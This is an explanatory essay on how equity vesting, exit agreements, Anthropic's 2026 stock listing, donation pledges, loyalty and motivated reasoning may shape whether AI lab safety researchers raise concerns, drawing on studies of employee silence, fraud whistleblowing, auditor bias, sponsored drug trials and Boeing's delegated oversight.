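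One applicant to Anthropic told Axios that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote anonymously online that they had honestly said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer had not seemed to like the answer.

Recruits who are asked the question at least learn that the company might one day do this. But it is a weak test of motives, because anyone can say the right thing and some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching. It could even count against the people a safety team most needs. Telling people unwelcome things is a large part of a safety researcher's job, and an applicant who admits to caring about the money has shown a willingness to do that.

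Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay may do more to protect researchers' independence. The company assigns each recruit to a level with fixed pay, and Amodei said it would not make counter-offers to keep people. OpenAI's counter-offers to people tempted by a start-up reportedly included bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more. A manager who can offer such sums can also reward agreeable staff. Fixed levels make this harder, although a manager may still influence promotions.

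### What people lose by leaving

Because shares vest over time, the cost of leaving depends on when a researcher leaves and how the share price has changed. Suppose a researcher joins a lab with a $4 million share grant that vests evenly over four years. If the researcher leaves after one year, they keep $1 million and forfeit $3 million. If the shares have quadrupled in value by then, they forfeit $12 million.

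| Leaves after | Keeps, at the original price | Forfeits, at the original price | Keeps, if shares have quadrupled | Forfeits, if shares have quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| 2 years | $2 million | $2 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| 3 years | $3 million | $1 million | $12 million | $4 million |
| 4 years | $4 million | $0 | $16 million | $0 |

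At the higher share price, an early employee earns $4 million in shares for each extra year at the lab, on top of salary. A colleague who joins later with a $4 million grant at the new price earns $1 million a year in shares. A rising share price therefore gives early employees a stronger financial reason to stay than newer employees have, and at a safety-minded lab the early employees are probably the ones who cared most about its mission.

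The cost of leaving falls to zero after four years, when all the shares have vested, unless the company has added new grants. Over the same period, the researcher's financial interest in the share price grows. A researcher with $16 million in vested shares can resign without losing any of them, but a finding that cuts the share price by 10% will cost them $1.6 million whether or not they still work there. Researchers have a financial reason to want the company to do well until they sell or give away their shares.

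How much researchers lose also depends on where they go. A rival lab that is keen to hire them can offer new shares to replace the ones they forfeit. A charity cannot, so someone who leaves the industry after a year loses the full $12 million. Leaving over an objection to one company therefore costs much less than leaving over an objection to the whole AI race. Some people accept the loss anyway, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested.

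### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could also lose their vested equity if they refused to sign the company's exit papers, which included a non-disparagement clause.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had joined hoping that the company would put much more into safety research as its models became more capable, and had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The exit papers would have barred him from criticizing the company. The papers and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested shares in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife thought hard and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more to them than the shares. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

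Unlike ordinary vesting, which makes it expensive to leave, these terms made it expensive to criticise OpenAI after leaving. Someone who resigned kept every vested share if they signed the agreement and said nothing critical. The terms therefore made the silence of former employees as hard to interpret as that of current staff. A former employee who had not criticised OpenAI before May 2024 may have been content, or may have stayed quiet only because they had signed.

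After the terms became public that month, OpenAI said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers, would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and would not enforce the promises former employees had already signed. Its leaders said they had not known about the threat to vested shares. Kokotajlo welcomed the change but was concerned that the company had acted only under public pressure and that leaders who had approved the policy claimed not to know about it.

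Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, says OpenAI fired him just before his first shares were due to vest, then offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit papers. He refused. Offering people shares they have not yet earned is easier to defend than threatening to take away shares they have earned, because those who refuse keep everything their contract had already given them. But if they accept, the public loses the same information.

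### Share sales and the stock-market listing

Employees of a private company can be rich on paper and still have trouble paying for a house, because they usually need the company's permission to sell their shares. Gülen (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* that Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell shares in February 2026, at a valuation of about $350 billion. A sale like this makes people less financially dependent on the company, because they can put some of their money elsewhere. Including former employees matters too, because if only current staff could sell, anyone thinking of resigning would have to consider that they might be stuck with their shares for years.

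Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at $83 a share. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the combined wealth of its employees at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows the calculation, which multiplies $83 by the 2.8 billion shares the company has promised through options and restricted stock units. A typical employee could not leave with nearly that much, because the total ignores tax and the cost of exercising options, and such promises normally include shares that have not vested. At least 400 early hires are also worth $100 million or more each, which raises the average.

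Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Someone with $10 million in vested shares could therefore have sold $1 million worth, before tax, on the first day and kept the other $9 million in stock. The price fell by 8.5% on the second day, which would have reduced the value of the remaining shares by about $765,000.

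For now, the listing probably makes staff think more about the share price, since they can check it every day but can sell very little. It does less to keep them in their jobs, because people who resign do not lose the chance to sell their vested shares. Former employees were also among those who could sell on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

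The dates when employees can sell shares can also affect how urgent a safety flaw seems to a researcher, even one who obeys the law. A researcher might find a serious flaw in January and be able to sell a third of their shares in February. The law generally forbids trading on important information that the public does not have, but the researcher would still be better off if the flaw turned out to be minor, or if further tests took until March.

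After the restrictions end, staff who sell will be much freer to object, because they could lose their jobs without the hardship that stopped some engineers in Widder's study from doing so. But they will still forfeit any unvested shares if they leave, and wealth may not make people feel as secure as outsiders expect. A financial adviser told Axios that engineers with "a ton of equity" very often ask what would happen if their success ended.

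If money has been keeping worried people at Anthropic, more of them are likely to resign over safety once they can sell their shares. Resignations of every kind will probably rise then, because newly rich people also leave to travel or start companies. A more useful test would compare safety staff who sold most of their shares with similar colleagues who kept theirs, to see whether the sellers became more willing to object.

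Owning ordinary shares gives employees little say in what the company does and almost no power to stop it, though they would lose a great deal if it stopped. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the founders have 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Other employees receive a special class of stock that has no financial value and lets them vote only on certain limited matters.

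### Donation pledges

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme for donating shares, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share.

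People who give away shares no longer stand to gain from them personally, and someone who plans to donate most of their wealth may find it easier to risk losing it. But the company's match increases what a charity loses when the share price falls. Suppose a long-serving employee pledges shares worth $2 million and the company adds shares worth $6 million. If bad news about a model then halves the share price, the charity loses $4 million. If the employee had kept the shares and pledged nothing, they would have lost $1 million. For someone who cares as much about the charity as about their own savings, the loss is four times as large under the scheme.

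This lasts only until the charity sells. An employee who wanted to protect their judgment could donate as early as possible and ask the recipient to sell at once, but the restrictions on gifts rule that out for most shares until the spring.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Staff who have no shares left could still want the share price to rise, because good causes would get more.

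The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity are looser, because they are not legally binding and the registration statement calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the listing price, so a founder who gives away the full 80% would still have about $4 billion. The founders' stakes matter more than any tester's shares because Amodei is one of the two people who make the final decision on what Anthropic releases.

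Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who founded Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit still benefits financially if Anthropic's value rises.

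## Whether commitment makes people speak up or stay silent

A safety researcher who has sold their shares can afford to lose their job but may still badly want to keep it. If they joined the lab to prevent a disaster, they may stay silent because dismissal would end their chance to influence what the company does next. The same commitment could also lead them to object when a release looks dangerous.

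A simple inequality shows how. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for lab staff. Suppose a worker speaks up if

p × V > q × (L + I)

Here p is the chance that the warning changes the decision, and V is the value of that change to the worker. The chance of losing the job for speaking up is q, the money lost with it is L, and the value the worker puts on staying influential is I.

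If a warning has a 5% chance of working and the worker values success at $6 million, the expected benefit of speaking up is $300,000. If speaking up also carries a 20% chance of dismissal, and dismissal would lose the worker $1 million, the expected loss is $200,000, so a worker who puts no value on influence will speak up. A worker who values their influence at another $1 million would lose $2 million if dismissed, which raises the expected loss to $400,000, so they will stay silent.

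Commitment raises both V and I. The table shows what happens when both are three times as large, with q and L unchanged.

| Worker | p | V | I | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts no value on influence | 5% | $6 million | $0 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Speaks |
| Values influence | 5% | $6 million | $1 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | Silent |
| Three times as committed | 5% | $18 million | $3 million | $900,000 | $800,000 | Speaks |
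| Three times as committed, less hopeful | 3% | $18 million | $3 million | $540,000 | $800,000 | Silent |

If speaking up has a 5% chance of success, a worker with enough commitment will speak. At 3%, no amount of commitment is enough, because each increase adds more to the expected loss than to the benefit. Managers who sometimes change their minds should therefore hear more objections from their most committed staff, while managers who never do may hear the fewest from them.

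### What people with a calling put up with

Zookeepers often accept low pay and hard conditions for work they care about. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers, then tested their findings with a survey of keepers at 157 zoos. Keepers with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in their work. They were more likely to see it as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay for it, and they held their zoo to a higher standard. BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* lists other hardships, including discomfort, danger and lost personal time.

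A sense of duty makes it harder to quit, so a manager can ask more of people who have it. But someone who holds the zoo to a higher standard will also find more to complain about. Similarly, a lab that recruits people on its mission should expect them to judge it by that mission. The survey measured what zookeepers thought and what they gave up, but not whether they confronted anyone, so it supports both effects without showing which is larger.

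Other people may also expect committed workers to put up with more. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020) tested this in seven studies and a meta-analysis in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*. People thought it more acceptable to make employees work unpaid, give up a weekend with their family or do demeaning tasks unrelated to their job if they were passionate about the work. People tended to assume that passionate workers would have volunteered and that they found the work rewarding in itself.

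If executives at a lab think the same way, they may give the safety team less computing time than it asks for, or later access to a model than it wants, assuming that such dedicated people will manage. They may also discount any hint that someone will resign. Commitment would then make warnings less likely to work. However, most people in such experiments only judge imaginary workers, and a manager who depends on a particular researcher has more reason to be careful.

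### Loyalty and the threat to leave

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman (1970) argued that attachment to an organisation, which he called loyalty, could make criticism more likely. When people can leave easily, those who care most about quality may go at the first sign of decline, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty makes leaving harder, so these people stay longer and have a reason to try to put things right.

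Zhang, reviewing the book, describes loyalty in this sense as a fairly rational belief that over time "the right turns will more than balance the wrong ones". A researcher can check this belief by keeping track of the lab's good and bad decisions. But it can also excuse silence about any particular decision, because one bad decision never disproves it.

Hirschman also thought that managers take complaints more seriously when the person making them could leave, because they can safely ignore someone who never will. But if the person leaves at once, managers have no time to listen. Loyalty therefore makes criticism most effective when it delays departure without ruling it out. In the example above, the silent worker who values influence at $1 million would speak up if the chance of success rose from 5% to 7%, and a believable threat to resign might raise it that much.

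Many AI researchers can easily move from one lab to another, so by Hirschman's argument a lab whose safety staff felt no attachment to it would quickly lose its critics. Loyalty to the company gives a researcher a reason to stay and argue, but a researcher loyal only to the cause can pursue it at a competitor. Hirschman's argument is about organisations in general and includes no measure of how much loyalty is too much.

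### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about times when they had said nothing. The employees were taking part-time MBA classes and worked in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up.

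The table lists the consequences they feared, with the part of the inequality that each one affects. Many people gave more than one reason.

| What they feared | Share who mentioned it | Part of the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Influence (I) |
| Damaging relationships | 27.5% | Influence (I) |
| Making no difference | 25% | Chance of success (p) |
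| Losing the job or a promotion | 22.5% | Chance of dismissal (q) and money (L) |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 20% | None |

The two most common fears were about a person's standing with coworkers. Milliken and colleagues explain that this standing matters so much because once people call someone a troublemaker, they may hear a simple question from that person as an attack. They stop inviting that person to important discussions and become less willing to help. The person then does the job less well, which seems to confirm the label.

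A worker can therefore lose influence without losing the job. The inequality leaves out this loss, so it understates the cost of speaking. Suppose a worker who speaks up has only a 10% chance of being dismissed and losing $1 million in pay, but a 30% chance of keeping the job and losing influence worth $1 million. The expected cost is at least $400,000, as much as for the silent worker in the first table. Safety testers depend heavily on goodwill, since they need other teams to give them early versions of models, explain odd results and invite them to planning meetings.

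About a quarter of the interviewees could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of this group were comfortable discussing a specific task or project but not how the organisation was run. The engineers in Widder's study likewise had much more success raising small concerns than large ones.

People also learned from one another to stay silent. Twenty-six of the 34 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had been humiliated for speaking up, but others had only seen it happen or heard about it. Milliken and colleagues add that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. In the inequality, q is the worker's own guess, and a wrong guess is as effective as a correct one at keeping people silent.

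The 40 interviewees were volunteers from one city. Many had little seniority, and a third blamed their silence on their own inexperience or low rank. The interviewers also asked for examples of silence, so the figure of 34 out of 40 shows that nearly everyone has kept quiet at some point, but not how often they did so compared with speaking up.

Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, summarise a theory they published in 2000 about why silence can spread through an organisation. They think it starts with managers, who dislike bad news and find it especially threatening when it comes from subordinates. Some managers also believe that employees are self-interested, that the people at the top know best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers rarely ask for criticism and tend to dismiss it when they get it. Employees notice, stop offering it, and become less committed, and the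 managers then feel they were right about their employees.

Rumour makes people even less likely to speak up. If someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the objection was the reason, whether or not it was. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers could have this effect, because colleagues who cannot tell which side is right may still decide it is safer to say less. Managers can then mistake this silence for agreement.

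The theory is plausible, but Morrison and Milliken aimed to explain collective silence, not to measure it. Some of the conditions they describe do not fit the labs well. Executives who publicly say that their own products could be catastrophic can clearly discuss bad news. They may still resist it when it concerns their own decisions, and a chief executive who has worried about AI for many years may be especially confident that he or she knows best.

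### Loyalty to colleagues and loyalty to everyone else

Reporting a colleague can feel both fair and disloyal. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, examined this conflict in five online studies, each with between 83 and 157 people. In the first, participants said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the differences in willingness between people. Their separate scores for fairness and loyalty did not reliably predict willingness to report.

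Participants were also less willing to report people they were close to. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average willingness was 5.32 for a stranger and 4.27 for a close relative.

In two of the other studies, participants first wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who defended fairness were then more willing to report offences (4.98 versus 4.47 in one study and 4.67 versus 4.30 in the other). The essays made the clearest difference when the offender was a friend or relative, and almost none when the offender was a stranger.

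Waytz and colleagues also asked people about real decisions. The 61 who described reporting someone rated fairness an average of 8.0 out of 10 as a reason, and loyalty 4.7. The 74 who described keeping quiet rated loyalty 7.6 and fairness 4.5. Because people may have described their motives inaccurately in hindsight, the last study had participants make a new decision about reporting. They saw careless work, supposedly by an earlier worker, and rated whether the researchers should block that person from future studies. Those who had just written about fairness among workers averaged 4.36 out of 7 on willingness to report, compared with 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty.

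None of the participants risked a job, a friendship or any money by reporting. The experiments show that loyalty can hold people back even when they have nothing to lose by speaking up, but not how loyalty compares with financial pressures such as a mortgage or a large grant of shares. The finding about friends is probably the most relevant to a lab, where the person who approved a hurried safety test is often a colleague the researcher is friendly with.

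Loyalty can also lead people to speak up. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people might report more if they saw reporting as a "larger loyalty", to society rather than to their immediate group. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between such loyalties, and that thinking about a situation more abstractly affects their choice. Reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to might therefore make reporting easier.

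At a frontier lab, loyalty to humanity could make safety staff more or less willing to speak up. They already think a great deal about humanity, which should help them see past their team. But if they believe humanity's best hope is for their company to stay ahead of less careful rivals, loyalty to humanity will also give them a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. This wider loyalty encourages people to speak up only if they can imagine the company being bad for the world.

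### Who exposes fraud, and what money does

Employees sometimes expose corporate fraud even though speaking up can harm them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Among the cases exposed by someone other than the company's own management, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%.

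Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many said they would not do it again. Others stayed anonymous, in either 37% or 45% of the employee cases (the paper contains both figures). The named group had fewer than twenty people, all of whom had decided that speaking was worth the risk. People who expected worse presumably kept quiet, so no newspaper wrote about them.

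Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, is the best-known insider at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. She raised her concerns with her bosses, but Dyck and colleagues do not count her as the whistleblower in their study. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the scandal. They think the safest course for a subordinate who discovers a fraud is to change jobs quickly and say nothing, which leaves the public unaware of the fraud.

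A financial reward can outweigh the expected cost of speaking up. An American law on fraud against the government lets people who bring forward evidence collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are far more common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Three of these whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, an average of $46.7 million. A 5% chance of that average award would be worth more than $2.3 million, several times the expected cost of speaking up in the inequality's examples, although the cases took five to ten years.

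Dyck and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Heavy regulation alone did not explain it, since employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud, and neither did differences in how many layers of management companies had. The prospect of a reward also did not seem to attract baseless claims, since health care had a smaller share of weak lawsuits than other industries. But they did not measure how much the workers cared about patients. Health care attracts people who want to help others, while the other regulated industries include banking and electricity, so commitment may explain part of what looks like the effect of money.

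Employers can also pay people in ways that discourage them from reporting misconduct. Stock options let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. False accounts usually raise the share price, so an employee with options gains while the deception lasts. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more options during years of misreporting than in other years, and more than comparable companies did.

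The study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, misreporting companies had granted ordinary staff options worth 2.44% of all shares where no employee blew the whistle, and 1.37% where one did. The study concluded that options discourage employees from reporting misconduct and encourage them to go along with it.

A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called this evidence "largely circumstantial" and said further research was needed to rule out other explanations. For example, fast-growing companies may grant many options and also have contented staff who see less to report, or executives who are generous with options may also be better at hiding fraud. Comparing companies cannot show whether any particular employee knew about the fraud and kept quiet because of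 their options.

Employees who own shares may also treat safety concerns differently from accounting fraud. Exposing a fraud normally lowers the share price at once, whereas a warning about a model might prevent a disaster that would cost shareholders far more. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes a similar argument for expecting people with stock to report more, because a company's long-term value depends partly on stopping abuses before they get out of control. This argument should apply best to people who cannot sell their shares for a long time.

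### How AI researchers differ from the people in these studies

Many AI researchers can expect several companies to compete for them the week after leaving a job, unlike most of the MBA students, zookeepers and fraud whistleblowers. If the silent worker who values influence at $1 million could immediately find an equally well-paid job, L would be zero, the expected cost of speaking would fall from $400,000 to $200,000, and the worker would speak.

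The study of corporate fraud found some evidence for this among financial analysts, who assess companies for investors. Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud had been on an annual list of the best in their field, compared with 9.8% of other analysts covering the same companies. The analysts who exposed a fraud were also less likely than the others to be demoted in the next two years, although the sample was small. Dyck and colleagues suggest that successful analysts have less to fear, and that perhaps only people with an established reputation can make such an accusation credibly. On this evidence, well-known safety researchers should be much freer to speak than someone in their first year at a lab.

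Researchers who leave a lab can replace their salary more easily than their influence. Someone who spent three years earning the trust of the people who train a company's models would have to start again elsewhere, and might end up at a rival whose models worry them more. Rivals may also hesitate to hire someone known for criticising an employer in public. The lawyer for one whistleblower at Xerox said his client would never work in corporate America again. AI researchers have scarcer skills than most Xerox employees did, but their employers also have more secrets to protect.

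The other large difference is that most fraud whistleblowers report something illegal. They can point to a rule, take their evidence to a regulator that has to consider it, and sometimes collect a reward. About a third of the named employees in the fraud study also seemed to be protecting themselves from legal liability. A safety researcher, however, may believe that a lawful release is reckless. In that case, there may be no authority with the power to stop it, no money for the government to recover and no legal danger in staying quiet. Stronger legal protection would make speaking up less risky, but the chance of success might still be low.

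Warnings about risk are also hard to prove right. A tester who correctly says that a release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster will seem to have been wrong 98 times out of 100. After a few such warnings, colleagues may start to see the tester as an alarmist, which is close to the label that Milliken's interviewees feared most. An accountant who finds false invoices does not have this problem, because later events don't change whether the invoices are false.

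There is little direct evidence on how often lab staff censor themselves. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if outside reviewers checked whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. Drawing on research from other fields, they suggest that employees may tell a reviewer about breaches they have not mentioned to senior management. They also list self-censorship as a practical obstacle to such reviews. An outside reviewer has little power to punish employees for being candid, but the reviewer's report would normally go to management, which can punish them.

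## Whether an employer's interest changes what experts conclude

A safety researcher who voices every concern can still mislead the public if working for the lab has changed what they worry about. Motivated reasoning can cause this change without any dishonesty, because it affects how convincing the researcher finds the evidence.

Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, then runs five tests. Each worrying result should double the odds of a flaw, and each clean one should halve them. Three results are worrying and two are clean, so the odds should end at two to one, a probability of 67%. But the tester finds the worrying results slightly unconvincing, perhaps because the prompts seemed unnatural, and gives them half their proper weight. Each then multiplies the odds by about 1.4 (the square root of 2) instead of 2, and the probability ends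 at 41%. The tester now thinks the model is probably safe, despite having reported every result truthfully.

Honesty does not protect people from errors they do not notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A law against lying will not stop an auditor from signing a client's flawed accounts if the auditor sincerely believes they are sound.

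### One case file, two readings

Lawsuits are useful for studying this because two people can read the same evidence while wanting opposite outcomes. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 MBA students a case about a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly made each student a plaintiff or a defendant, and gave everyone the same 27 pages of background, testimony and witness reports. The students guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading those pages, and earned money or marks for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with simulated legal fees added every five minutes.

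Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, even though both sides had a reason to be accurate. About a third of the pairs failed to settle. Babcock and colleagues asked another group of students to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In that group the gap was only $4,676, small enough to be due to chance, and one pair in 23 failed to settle.

In the researchers' earlier work, warning people about the bias had made no difference. Those who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. A training course on bias may therefore do little to reduce it among a lab's testers. Having them write the best case against their own verdict might do more.

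Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that the bias comes from the selective way people evaluate information. The basic result has held up fairly well. A 1995 version of the experiment found that people who knew their role settled less often, and Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) got similar results when they repeated it in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. But in *Upset but (almost) correct*, Verrina (2025) used more participants to closely follow the design of a different experiment on convenient beliefs, and found that beliefs leaned slightly the other way, if at all.

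People can come to favour a side quickly and with nothing to gain. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who took part in mock Supreme Court arguments about insider trading. The students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the accused trader or sit as a justice. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win the real case. More than half of the government's advocates predicted a win for the government, compared with fewer than a fifth of the trader's advocates. The proportion among the justices was in between.

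Most of these students had learned their role no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Spamann reminded some of them that they should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

The comparison with advocates is imperfect because safety testers aren't supposed to argue for a release. It fits better when the same person defends the lab's safety policy to officials and also judges test results.

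### Paying people to be accurate

An auditor's job is more like a tester's, since auditors check the accounts of the company that pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 professional auditors to judge five imaginary sets of accounts in areas where the rules gave no clear answer. They told half that the company had hired them and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

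An eight-point difference is modest, but it appeared even though nobody had a real client or stood to gain anything. The auditors also had reasons to guard against bias, since they had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The second experiment used real money and 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, and all read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first gave their clients a public opinion of the company's value, then gave a private valuation that only the researchers would see. The researchers told them to be impartial and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation chosen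 by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew their role had affected their valuations but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These estimates add up to about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

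Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias, but it may have reduced it. Moore and colleagues offered the payment to every adviser, so there was no unpaid group to compare them with. Three dollars is also a weak incentive.

The researchers varied how advisers earned the rest of their money. Some received a flat fee, some shared in the client's gains, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business. The method of payment made no significant difference to their private valuations. In a third experiment, where every adviser received a flat fee, sellers' advisers still valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' advisers at $11.3 million. More than half of these advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only a quarter were.

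Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a client influenced private beliefs more than money did. If this is true of labs, a researcher who has sold all their shares may still lean towards the employer because they work for it. But each experiment split only 56 advisers among six conditions, so it could easily have missed an effect of money. The sums involved were also only a few dollars, so the results can't establish what several million dollars in unvested shares would do.

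### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug companies, like AI labs, test their own products, and enough trials have been published to compare the companies' results with other people's. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources.

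The review gives its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that it worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. When the confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| What the studies reported or did | Risk ratio, sponsored against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
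|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The sponsored studies had better blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment), and there was no difference on the other standard checks. The reviewers inferred that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks cannot detect.

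A sponsor may pick a question whose answer it will like. TranspariMED (2017) lists the framing of questions, along with selective reporting of favourable results, among the ways sponsors influence outcomes. A company could run an otherwise impeccable trial that compares its new drug with a low dose of a rival's. The scientists who analyse the trial may have sound judgment, but doctors will still overestimate the drug.

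Sponsored trials may also produce more good results for an innocent reason, if companies pay mainly to test products that already look promising. This does not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results. If 80 of 100 independent studies drew conclusions that agreed with their results, about 66 of 100 sponsored ones would. That looks more like a failure of judgment, though it could also come from a manager editing the final paragraph, and the evidence is limited. The reviewers rated the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate.

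For AI, this means that checking whether a lab ran its safety tests properly is not enough. An outsider would also need to know which other tests the lab could have run, and whether it ran any that it did not report.

### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, does not have enough staff to review Boeing's new aircraft fully, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). It relies on Boeing employees to do much of the work. According to FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's report from 2024, more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the regulator's behalf. In this role they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays them.

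Two of Boeing's 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, which led Congress and the FAA to look more closely at whether these engineers were really independent. Several surveys had asked them or their colleagues about it, or soon did:

| Year | Who ran the survey | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 29% of engineers felt pressure over certification work |
| 2019 | Boeing | 44% reported undue pressure |
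| 2021 | FAA | 35% raised concerns about independence |
| 2022 | A Harvard professor hired by Boeing | 24% feared retaliation; 49% said interference had eased |

The 2016 figure comes from Fortune (2019), the 2021 figure from American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*, and the other two from The Spokesman-Review. The four figures do not form a trend, because the surveys asked different questions. In 2021 the FAA heard from only 32 of about 1,400 people, so its 35% represents roughly 11 engineers. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor, said that around 20% of employees at any large multinational typically fear retaliation, which makes 24% look less alarming. Business Insider reported that more than 80% of respondents in 2016 were confident that they could address concerns about undue pressure.

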